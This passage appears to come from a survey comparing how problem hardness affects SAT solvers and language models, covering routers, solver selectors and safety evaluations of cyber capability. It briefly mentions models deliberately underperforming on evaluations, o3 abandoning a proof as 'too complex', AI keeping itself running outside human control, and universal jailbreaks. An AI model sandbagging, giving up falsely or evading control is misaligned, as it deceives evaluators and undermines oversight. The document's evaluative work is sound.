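| Random, satisfiable | 2.5 | 92 | 100 | 38 |

If the same formulas were hard for the models and for Glucose, all three models would do better on ladders than on expanders. Two did, but Llama 4 did much worse on ladders. The random unsatisfiable formulas were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose but among the hardest for every model. Glucose's work on ladders and expanders differed only about threefold at these sizes, so comparing them is a less severe test than it might seem. The difference reached 51-fold only at about 60 variables, where the models' accuracy would be close to its floor.

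Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 also seem to reverse rank. Llama 4 leads by 23 points on expanders and trails by 25 on ladders, gaps of 2.7 and 3.0 standard errors. But all these formulas are unsatisfiable, so the scores only measure how often each model answered "unsatisfiable". Llama 4 may have reacted to something visible in the text, such as the shorter clauses that occur only in the ladder formulas. Changing the requirement at a single point would make each formula satisfiable. Testing the models on those versions too would show whether they can tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

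*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an equally weak link with newer models. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 329 combinatorial problems described in words, such as scheduling tasks and number squares. The models' average accuracy had a correlation of −0.15 with the logarithm of a solver's running time.

Larger problems were still harder overall. The strongest models scored 73% to 88% on an easier set and 19% to 67% on the harder one. Part of the drop comes from selection, because Pati and colleagues included a problem in the harder set only if at least one leading model had failed it.

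The amount a model writes is no better a proxy for solver effort. Verma found that the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote more on ladder formulas than on expander formulas with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. On the random unsatisfiable formulas, which Glucose solves almost immediately, it used nearly the whole limit every time it gave a verdict. With twice the limit and larger formulas, the amount it wrote did not clearly differ between ladders and expanders.

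### Memory, wording and order

A solver starts each formula from scratch, but a language model may have been trained on that formula or a similar one. Verma tested this with pigeonhole formulas, a textbook family stating that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole. Llama 3.3 correctly called all five standard versions unsatisfiable. Verma then renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which doesn't affect satisfiability, and the model was right on only 7% of the new versions. Llama 4 was right on 0% of the standard versions and 7% of the new ones.

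Llama 3.3 probably recognised the standard text. It also labelled 19% of satisfiable formulas made to look like pigeonhole formulas "unsatisfiable", compared with 2% of random formulas of the same size. Because the pattern did not hold for Llama 4, Verma concludes only that the models depend on surface form.

Srivastava and colleagues generate new problems for every test, but a model can still be familiar with the type of problem, which they regard as legitimate learning. This familiarity complicates sorting by hardness, because small textbook cases are likely to be both the easiest and the most familiar. If a model does well only on the easy group, its lead there may come from memorization.

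Details that do not affect the answer can change a language model's accuracy even when memory is not involved. When Es-sebbani and colleagues added filler clauses about unrelated variables, the models did worse on three of the four families, although an ordinary 2-SAT algorithm handles such clauses with little extra work. Shuffling the clauses changed accuracy on all four families and improved it on one. Replacing fixed sentences with short spy, heist or detective stories lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

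Translating a formula into another kind of problem can have a larger effect. Vertex cover asks for a limited number of points in a graph such that every line touches at least one of them. When Zhang, Chen and Chen translated their formula pairs into this form, GPT-5's paired score at 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%. Across all models, the verdicts on the two forms agreed 75% of the time, but agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct, since a model that always answers "yes" would agree 100% of the time.

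Solvers are also sensitive to how a formula is written. The order of the clauses and the numbering of the variables can affect which variable a solver guesses first, so a shuffled copy of a formula may take much more or less time to solve. This can determine whether the solver finishes within a time limit, but it does not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Running several shuffled copies of each instance would show how much of a lead depends on presentation, for both language models and solvers.

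### Repeated runs and early stopping

Language models vary more from one run to the next than most solvers do, so repeated attempts can help them. Repetition helps far more with satisfiable formulas than with unsatisfiable ones, because anyone can check an assignment. If a model finds a valid assignment on 10% of attempts, 20 independent attempts will produce at least one about 88% of the time. A bare answer of "unsatisfiable" includes nothing to check, so repeating the question can only produce a majority vote. Allowing many attempts therefore favours models whose errors fall on satisfiable formulas.

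Models also stop before finishing. Hazra and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 often explored only part of its search tree and then declared a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a case where o3 returned an empty proof, commenting that the problem was "too complex to resolve within given constraints". A complete solver, by contrast, reports "unsatisfiable" only after ruling out every assignment.

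A model may fail on a hard instance because it stopped trying early, as with the large puzzles on which models wrote less reasoning. Deliberate underperformance could produce the same results. Evaluators can test for early stopping by asking the model to continue or by checking whether it used most of its token limit.

### Models that can call a solver

A model that can run code can translate a problem into a formula, pass it to a solver and report the result, instead of searching for a solution itself. Hazra and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, which translated the menu puzzles for the solver MiniSat. Accuracy reached about 100% at every clause-to-variable ratio, so the dip disappeared and the ratio no longer predicted failure. The translation was easy, though, because every puzzle followed the same template.

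Pati and colleagues used problems that are harder to translate. They ran all 12 models twice, once without tools and once with a Python environment that included solvers. The models could use the environment for up to eight rounds, with at most 60 seconds for each piece of code. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of five models solved.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
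| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 66.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 |

The 12 models form 66 pairs, and 17 of those pairs (26%) change order when the models get tools, compared with about 10% when Srivastava and colleagues' results are sorted by difficulty. In one of the clear reversals, Grok 4.20 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 15.5 points without tools and trails it by 10.9 with them, and each gap is at least three standard errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, partly because it ran without extended reasoning and started from a low score.

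Letting models call a solver barely changed the correlation between the reference solver's running time and model accuracy, which was −0.14 with tools. The median problem took the reference solver only 2.5 seconds, so a model with a good translation would rarely have hit the 60-second limit. Many failures must therefore have had other causes, such as a faulty translation or slow code. The two Claude models, for instance, used brute-force loops in more than half of their code runs. Running time should matter more for the hardest 1% of problems, which took the reference solver more than ten minutes.

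The number of rounds also made a large difference. When Pati and colleagues cut off the recorded runs after four rounds instead of eight, some models lost up to 37 points. This figure probably overstates the effect of a four-round limit, since the models were not told of the limit and might have worked faster if they had been.

For a model with tools, a useful hardness measure would have to describe the translation from the problem's wording into solver input, for example by counting the kinds of constraint in that wording. Such a measure might go out of date quickly, because models can learn to use solvers better. *SAT-RL* (2026) presents a method for training them to do so over several rounds.

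Language models can also solve problems that specialised tools miss. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) compares systems built on GPT-5 and Qwen with a symbolic tool, PolySemist, on 171 synthesis problems, which require producing something that meets a formal specification. The two language-model systems between them solved 17 problems that PolySemist did not, and PolySemist solved 16 that neither of them did. A portfolio containing both kinds of program could therefore solve more of these problems than either kind alone.

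## Choosing a solver or a model for each instance

A portfolio is useful only if a selector can predict which solver to run on a new instance. Selectors can also reveal ranking reversals. If one solver were best in every group of instances that a selector could distinguish, the selector could do no better than run that solver every time. A selector that beats the single best solver on new instances must therefore be using features that predict where another solver does better. Failure to beat the single best solver does not rule out reversals, because the selector's features may be poor.

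### How SATzilla works

The version of SATzilla that Xu and colleagues entered in the 2007 SAT Competition started from seven solvers. They fitted the running-time models to results on formulas from earlier competitions, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per run. Many runs hit the limit, so their true running times were unknown. They estimated these times, refitted the models with the estimates, and repeated both steps until the estimates settled.

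They then tried every subset of the seven solvers and kept the subset that did best on separate formulas. Dropping a solver can help even if it is the fastest on some formulas, because imperfect predictions will sometimes lead to its use on the wrong ones. The version for random formulas kept only three solvers.

Given a new formula, SATzilla takes four steps:

1. It runs the solver March_dl04 for five seconds and then SAPS, a local-search solver, for two. These "presolvers" deal with easy formulas before SATzilla spends any time on features.
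2. It computes the formula's features, 48 in this version. If this takes more than 60 seconds, it runs a fixed backup solver instead.
3. It predicts each solver's running time twice, with one model fitted to satisfiable formulas and one fitted to unsatisfiable formulas. It combines the two predictions according to how likely the formula is to be satisfiable, judging by its features.
4. It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

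Guessing satisfiability in advance worked better than one might expect. The guess was right for 94% of random formulas and 70% of handmade ones.

More than 30 solvers competed in 2007, and SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. Two of the golds were for handmade formulas and one was for random formulas. In Xu and colleagues' own tests on random formulas, SATzilla was more than three times as fast on average as March_dl04, the best single solver. On industrial formulas, it was about 23% faster than the best single solver and solved 9% more formulas.

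Some of this gain comes from running two very different solvers briefly, one after the other, which helps even if nobody can predict which solver will succeed. Of the random formulas that March_dl04 had not solved in five seconds, SAPS solved 29% within two seconds.

### How much a selector needs to know

A much simpler selector later beat SATzilla. In *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, Nikolić, Marić and Janičić (2011) described each formula by 29 features that take less than half a second to compute on average. For a new formula, their program finds the nine most similar training formulas and runs the solver that did best on them. They tested it on the 1,143 formulas of the 2009 SAT Competition, with 13 solvers to choose from. The table gives the number of formulas solved. MXC08 was the best single solver on the training formulas.

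| Formulas | MXC08 | SATzilla | Nine nearest | Virtual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84 | 375 | 390 | 454 |
| Handmade | 124 | 128 | 149 | 188 |
| Industrial | 147 | 132 | 153 | 174 |
| All | 355 | 635 | 692 | 816 |

The nearest-neighbour selector captured 73% of the headroom, and SATzilla captured 61%. But of the 337 formulas that the nearest-neighbour selector gained over MXC08, 306 were random ones, on which MXC08 did badly. Much of that gain could have come from telling random formulas from industrial ones and running a solver known to be good on the random ones. On industrial formulas that had not appeared in earlier contests, MXC08 solved 82 and neither selector solved more than 80.

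Hoos and colleagues needed even fewer features for QBF. They worked with circuit QBFs, which keep the formula as a network of "and" and "or" gates instead of converting it into clauses. Their portfolio consisted of QuAbS, Qfun, Qute and GhostQ. They took the 731 formulas from the 2016 and 2017 contests that at least one of these solvers could solve in 900 seconds, and randomly set aside 182 for a final test.

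One of their selectors used just two structural parameters, the number of quantifier blocks and the circuit depth (the length of the longest chain of gates). They scored it by PAR10, which resembles PAR-2 but counts an unfinished formula as ten times the time limit. In cross-validation on the 549 training formulas, where each tenth was used to test a selector trained on the rest, it closed 97% of the headroom. On the 182 formulas set aside, it closed 88% of the headroom and solved 178 formulas, compared with 147 for QuAbS, the best single solver on that set.

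The 88% is the better estimate, because Hoos and colleagues had also tuned the selector's settings on the cross-validation split. Adding more features hardly helped. A selector using all their features, including trial runs of Qute, closed 91% of the gap on the held-out formulas.

This is strong evidence that the number of blocks helps predict which solver will do well, as the different winners in Lonsing and Egly's groups suggested, but weaker evidence about why. Hoos and colleagues noticed that the available formulas have many blocks, deep circuits or neither, but never both, which suggests that they come from a few distinct sources. A random split also puts formulas from the same source in both the training and test sets. The two features may therefore work partly by identifying the source, and the selector might do worse on formulas from a new one.

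Solver selectors don't typically close 88% of the headroom. In *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?*, Kashgarani and Kotthoff (2021) ran 39 SAT solvers on 381 formulas from the main track of the 2018 competition. The PAR10 score was 17,586 seconds for the single best solver, 12,588 for the better of their two selectors and 9,256 for the virtual best solver, so the selector closed 60% of the headroom.

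They also tried avoiding the choice by running many solvers at once on one machine and taking the first answer, but the solvers slowed each other down by competing for memory. With ten running at a time, even the ideal result, which assumes knowing in advance which ten to run, was 13,062 seconds, slightly worse than the selector's.

### An audit of 66 language models

*Routeability Before Routing* (Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 66 language models on four benchmarks. For language models, a selector is usually called a router. The paper's basic router turns each question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the question's meaning. It uses the embedding to predict every model's score, then sends the question to the model with the highest predicted score.

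The table gives the main results. "Tied for best" is the share of models with the top score on the median question, and "one clear winner" is the share of questions on which a single model beat all the others. The last column is an average over 30 random splits of the questions into training and test sets.

| Benchmark | Single best model | Headroom | Tied for best | One clear winner | Headroom closed |
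|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 0.722 | 0.200 | 36% | 8.4% | +0.081 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.803 | 0.193 | 55% | 1.1% | −0.135 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 0.903 | 0.091 | 76% | 0.8% | −0.147 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.951 | 0.045 | 88% | 0.0% | −0.324 |

A negative number in the last column means the router did worse than always using the single best model. On GPQA it lost about 2.4 percentage points. On Omni-MATH it gained about 1.6 points, but the p-value was 0.09 after a correction for multiple comparisons, so even this gain could be due to chance.

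Lu and colleagues tried larger embeddings, clustering the questions, other prediction methods, and falling back on the single best model when the router was unsure. None of these consistently beat the single best model. On Omni-MATH, with a portfolio of seven models chosen at random, the router scored 6.7 points below the best of the full 66. It beat that model only when the portfolio had about 33 models or more.

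Headroom was almost the same for QBF as for GPQA and Omni-MATH, so it doesn't explain the contrast between them. On the 182 formulas that Hoos and colleagues set aside, the best single solver left 19% unsolved and the virtual best solver, which uses the best solver for each formula, left none, so the headroom was 19 points. Two simple counts were enough to capture most of it, while embeddings with hundreds of numbers captured none of the headroom on GPQA.

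### Ties and lucky guesses

Ties are part of the explanation. On the median GPQA question, 36 of the 66 models tie for best because they all answer correctly. Suppose someone trains a router to pick the best model and chooses one of the 36 at random as the correct label. A perfect router would match that label only one time in 36, so the training data would be mostly noise. Lu and colleagues avoid this by predicting every model's score and measuring how many points the router's choice loses.

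A router also learns little from ties. Two models that both answer a question correctly get the same score, but when two solvers both finish a formula, one is usually faster, so even an easy formula gives some information about which to choose. Very small differences in running time are mostly noise, however. When Hoos and colleagues plotted the best solver against block count and circuit depth, they included only formulas where the fastest solver was at least ten times faster than the next or was the only one to finish.

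Lucky guesses are a bigger problem, because they inflate the headroom itself. Suppose 20 models guess independently on a question with four options. The chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − (3/4)²⁰ ≈ 99.7%.

When models guess on four-option questions, the virtual best solver gets credit for nearly all of them, but a router has to choose a model before any answers are available, and whichever model it chooses will be right 25% of the time. With 66 models, the virtual best score on GPQA was 99.6%, about what we would expect if at least a few dozen models were guessing on every hard question. Models tend to choose the same wrong answers, so their guesses are not independent, but with this many models the virtual best score would be high anyway. Guessing rarely gives the right answer to the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH, which may be why it was the only benchmark to show any gain.

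Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates luck from headroom that a router could in principle use. If model m answers a question correctly with probability pₘ, a router that commits to one model can succeed with probability at most

R = the largest pₘ.

The virtual best solver succeeds with probability

U = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

if the k models' answers are independent. With ten models that are each right 10% of the time, R is 10% and U is 65%, so 55 points of the apparent headroom are out of any router's reach.

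Chen then measured the excess of U over R for 11 open models, with 30 answers from each model to each question. It averaged 0.4 points on GSM8K, 3.5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and 5.1 on a harder subset of GPQA. These figures are much smaller than 55 points because the models mostly gave consistent answers. The models ran at a low temperature, which reduces randomness, so a higher temperature would probably increase the excess. *The Capability Frontier*, a 2026 study of the same kind of ideal router, corrects for a related bias. When each model has made only a few attempts, the highest average is likely to be partly due to luck.

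*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, also suggests that luck on a single attempt accounts for only a small part of the headroom. The researchers gave nine models ten attempts at each question and counted a model as correct only if most of its attempts were correct. About 93% of the gap between the best router and the virtual best solver remained.

However, repeated attempts cannot remove every kind of luck. A model that cannot solve a question may still choose option B every time. If B is right, its success probability on that question is 100%, and both Chen's R and the majority vote count this as ability. A router could predict such a success only if the model's tendency to choose B were related to the features of the question. Some of the remaining headroom is therefore probably unpredictable from the question alone, though neither study shows how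 much.

### Why the analogy with solvers is incomplete

Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues call the analogy between routing and solver selection useful but incomplete. They write that the features and the table of results are comparatively stable in solver selection. In routing, the router has to work from the meaning of a question, scores are coarse and often tied, and the choice of models in the portfolio can matter more than anything else.

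The features also differ in how closely they relate to the way the solvers or models work. Proof theory gives a reason why the number of quantifier blocks should matter to expansion and clause learning. An embedding mainly describes a question's subject, and that is often a poor guide to which of two strong models will answer correctly.

Other studies support this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared routers on a portfolio of 20 small models and 15 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

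| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single best model | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 |
| Virtual best | 91.6 |

The best router captured about 17% of the headroom. It did slightly worse than a rule based only on which dataset a question comes from, so it may have learned little more than to tell mathematics from programming. The SAT selectors similarly gained most by treating random formulas differently, but this kind of coarse distinction helped far more with solvers.

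More elaborate routers do not help much. *The Routing Plateau* compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and on average only 0.22 points separate the top five. A nearest-neighbour method, much like the one that beat SATzilla, is close to the top on every benchmark. Even the best routers are 10.6 to 29.4 points below the virtual best. When the researchers increased the training data more than tenfold, used larger embedding models and trained routers end to end, accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average. They conclude that routers mostly learn which models are better overall.

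In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested 26 recent models more directly for specialisation. They found that the Rasch model, which rules out reversals, fitted the results well. Adding as many as eight further dimensions on which models could differ reduced the average prediction error only from 0.27 to 0.24. Stronger models were usually ahead at every level of difficulty. The researchers allow that specialisation may matter more when choosing among frontier models of similar strength.

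### Saving money without a reversal

Most routers are instead meant to save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model. This can work even if the expensive model is better on every kind of question, as long as its lead is small on some of them.

Under the Rasch model, the gain from using a model of ability θ₁ instead of a weaker one of ability θ₂ on a question of difficulty d is

σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d).

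The stronger model's lead is largest on questions whose difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities, and it shrinks towards zero where both usually succeed or both usually fail. If the abilities are 2 and 0, the lead is 46 points at difficulty 1 but only 4 points at difficulty −3 or 5. A router that aims for the most correct answers per dollar should therefore use the cheap model for the hardest questions as well as the easiest. Wang and colleagues confirmed this pattern. When only a fifth of the questions could go to the expensive model, sending it those between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave an accuracy 6.3 points higher than sending it the hardest fifth.

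One of the strongest recent results comes from Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*. Their portfolio had five options: gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b at two levels, and deepseek-v4-flash. A small language model reads each question without answering it. From its internal activations, simple linear models predict each option's chance of success and the length of its answer, which largely determines the cost. The router then chooses the option with the highest value of

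V · (predicted chance of success) − (predicted cost),

where V is what a correct answer is worth to the user.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the router reached 90% of deepseek-v4-flash's accuracy at 49% of the cost of using that model for every problem. Part of this saving comes simply from accepting lower accuracy, which allows the use of cheaper models. By Milios and Pal's figures for each option alone, choosing at random between gpt-oss-20b at low effort and gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, in the right proportions, would reach the same accuracy at about 68% of the cost. When the router used each option's median answer length instead of a predicted length, its cost rose to 69%, so nearly all of its advantage over random choice came from predicting length.

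Predicting length saved 9% to 33% on eight of nine datasets and almost nothing on the ninth, where the answers were all short and similar. The saving also depends on having a cheap model that can solve many of the problems. Without gpt-oss-20b at low effort, the saving on LiveCodeBench fell from 28% to 6.5%. Savings vary as much for older routers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, a 2026 paper, notes that RouteLLM, which chooses between a strong and a weak model, reportedly cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on one benchmark but only 1.41 on another.

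Commercial routers do less well. Wang and colleagues tested six of them in 14 settings. They compared each router with a random choice between two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that made the cost equal. None beat the random choice, and in 13 of the 14 settings the routers did significantly worse, by up to 10.5 points. The main reason was probably the choice of models, since Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 at 4% of the price, and a router that spread questions over many other models was bound to lose. Wang and colleagues' own router, which used the same two models, did no better than random choice either, because there was so little left to gain.

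They also object to rewarding routers for predicting answer length. In one of their tests, sending the expensive model the 20% of questions with the shortest answers cost 1.5% as much as sending it the hardest 20%, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower. This should suit someone who pays by the token and values every correct answer equally, but not someone who pays for a strong model to solve hard problems, because the router reserves that model for questions with short answers, which tend to be easier.

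## Sorting safety evaluations by hardness

A router only has to predict which model will do better on the next question. A safety evaluation has to support a decision about risk, and the part of the success curve that matters depends on what evaluators want to know:

- Can the model do the most dangerous tasks at all? Only the hard end of the curve bears on this.
- Does it fail at tasks that people trust it with? The answer lies at the easy end.
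- Will it misbehave? There may be no curve for this, because misbehaviour has no obvious order from easy to hard.

### Equal averages and a danger threshold

Suppose two models each attempt 100 hacking tasks. The evaluator has decided beforehand that any model with a true success rate of 40% or more on the hard tasks needs strict safeguards.

| Tasks | Number | Solved by model A | Solved by model B |
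|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 48 | 36 |
| Medium | 30 | 11 | 14 |
| Hard | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The averages are equal, but only B reaches the threshold, so B is the more dangerous model if an attacker uses it. B also fails 28% of the easy tasks, which makes it the less reliable assistant for routine security work. If the benchmark had twice as many easy tasks, A would average 72% and B 64%, and anyone who looked only at the average would mistake A for the more dangerous model.

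With only 20 hard tasks, luck can greatly affect the score. A model whose true success rate is 40% would solve four or fewer of them about 5.1% of the time, and three or fewer about 1.6% of the time. At the usual 5% level, the evaluator can rule out that a model has reached the 40% threshold only if it solves three or fewer. A model that solved six would score 30%, but its true rate could easily be above the threshold. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company takes precautions when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level.

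### Cyber tasks sorted by skill and by time

Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, sorts its tasks by first-solve time. Government testers from the UK, the EU and Australia used it on two open models, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes it as difficult for them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its own tasks by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the sizes of the tiers in a 70-task version:

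| Tier | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Models have improved quickly on these tiers. Success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

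AISI also sorts its tasks by the time an expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from AISI, reports that the 80% time horizon doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Of the next models, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 did the same on five, although AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep the tasks from becoming too easy. AISI could no longer use these tasks to find where the strongest models start to fail, which is the main thing an evaluator of dangerous abilities needs to know.

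For harder tests, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack through a long chain of steps. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on all four tiers of short tasks. On The Last Ones, it kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled and ended level with the older Opus 4.5.

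DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have changed order between the short tasks and the range. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell behind Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the cyber frontier when it came out. If it was also weaker than Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, then V4-Pro was ahead of it there and the order reversed on the range. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from ten runs per model on one range. AISI also says it cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

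AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher than 78%. But 12 runs on one network are weak evidence about other networks. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Constantin mentions a misconfiguration that may have affected the result.

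The two models succeed equally often but differ in speed, as two solvers can when both solve the same formula. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

### Which tasks count as the hard end

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, asks models to break into real products with no planted flaws. It sorts these challenges into four bands by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the following success rates.

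| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra leads in every band where either model succeeded, so there is no reversal. The bands below Elite are a poor guide to difficulty, because both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in the lowest three bands.

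Small reversals in such tests should be interpreted cautiously. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* compares that model with GPT-5.5 on simpler tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol led by two points at avoiding detection and trailed by one or two points in the other two areas. In Irregular's later report, GPT-5.6 Sol scored four to six points lower in the same three areas, so differences of one or two points don't establish which model is better.

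GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest range every time but none of Irregular's Elite challenges, so whether it is dangerous at the hard end seems to depend on whose hard tasks we use. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a "Critical" threshold that a model can reach in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. Irregular's challenges relate mostly to the first and Zero Energy mostly to the second. According to Constantin, AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. Failing every Elite challenge does not contradict this, because a model only has to meet one of the two criteria.

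Google uses only hard challenges to judge whether a model has reached its cyber threshold, which keeps easy tasks from affecting the average. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set, but solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached an early-warning level but not the critical one. A combined score of 11 out of 25 would not have shown that the model solved nearly all of the old set and none of the new one.

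### METR's use of a time horizon to judge risk

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered the danger of AI making AI research more than ten times faster, and the danger of AI acquiring money and computers and keeping itself running outside human control. METR started from the model's 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and projected it six months ahead, using the top of the uncertainty range, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too short for either danger. It therefore judged the risk to be low.

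Progress used up much of that margin. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The projection covered only OpenAI's models and used an older set of tasks, so this estimate does not refute it. Codex-Max's horizon rose by almost half on the enlarged set, and raising the projection in proportion would put it at nearly 20 hours.

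A 50% success rate is also an arbitrary threshold for measuring danger. METR argued that an AI running itself in the real world would need to be very reliable, which makes the 80% horizon more relevant. An attacker who can keep trying to break in may need to succeed only once. The original fitted curve for Codex-Max gives it about a 15% chance of completing a 20-hour task, so at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 81% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a model often fails the same task every time and a failed attack may alert the defenders. Even so, evaluators of misuse should report the share of hard tasks a model solves at least once, alongside its average success rate.

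### Failures on easy tasks

The best-known study of the easy end, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models from 2020 to 2023 on tasks that included addition, anagrams and questions about geography and science. The researchers rated each question from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people they expected to fail it, and asked it in 15 wordings.

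Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but the models made mistakes at almost every level. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mostly on medium and hard questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. Earlier models often avoided answering, whereas larger models trained to follow instructions more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people checking the answers frequently missed the errors.

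Newer models can do most of those tasks, but studies still find things that people do easily and models do badly. *BrainBench* (2026) put 100 common-sense questions to eight Claude and GPT models. All eight got the same ten questions right in every run and the same three wrong in every run. The questions were meant to be trivial for people, but no one tested them on people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested models and only three people on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. The people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

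The same mismatch affects agents that operate a computer through its screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) classed tasks as easy if they took a person less than 30 minutes, but 44.4% of those were hard for the agents. The share rose to 57.4% for tasks of up to two hours and 76.3% for longer ones. The time a task takes a person therefore predicts agent failure, but even short tasks are far from safe to give to agents.

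Changes that look trivial to a person can also make a model fail an easy task. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on ten variants of each instruction. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5's score fell from 96.0% to 88.0% and Qwen3-32B's from 83.1% to 40.0%. If failures were random, the stricter scores would have been about 66% and 16%, so the failures must cluster on particular instructions. Identifying those instructions would help users more than reporting an average.

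A model's accuracy can drop sharply even on problems it rates as easy. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading detail in each problem. The detail lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and the drop was largest on problems that the model had rated as easy. Part of that pattern could be a floor effect, since accuracy can't fall on a problem the model never solves. Among problems that the model solved at least half the time without the detail, the average drop was 21.4 points.

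Evaluators need many easy tasks to show that a model is reliable on them. A model that fails one task in 1,000 and a model that fails one in 100 will both usually get a perfect score on 20 tasks, but the second will cause ten times as many accidents. A model has to pass about 3,000 tasks without a failure before evaluators can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. But most benchmarks drop easy tasks once every model passes them.

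### Attacker effort as a hardness measure

Misuse evaluations could be sorted by how much effort an attacker needs. A universal jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safety rules across many kinds of request. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find such a jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

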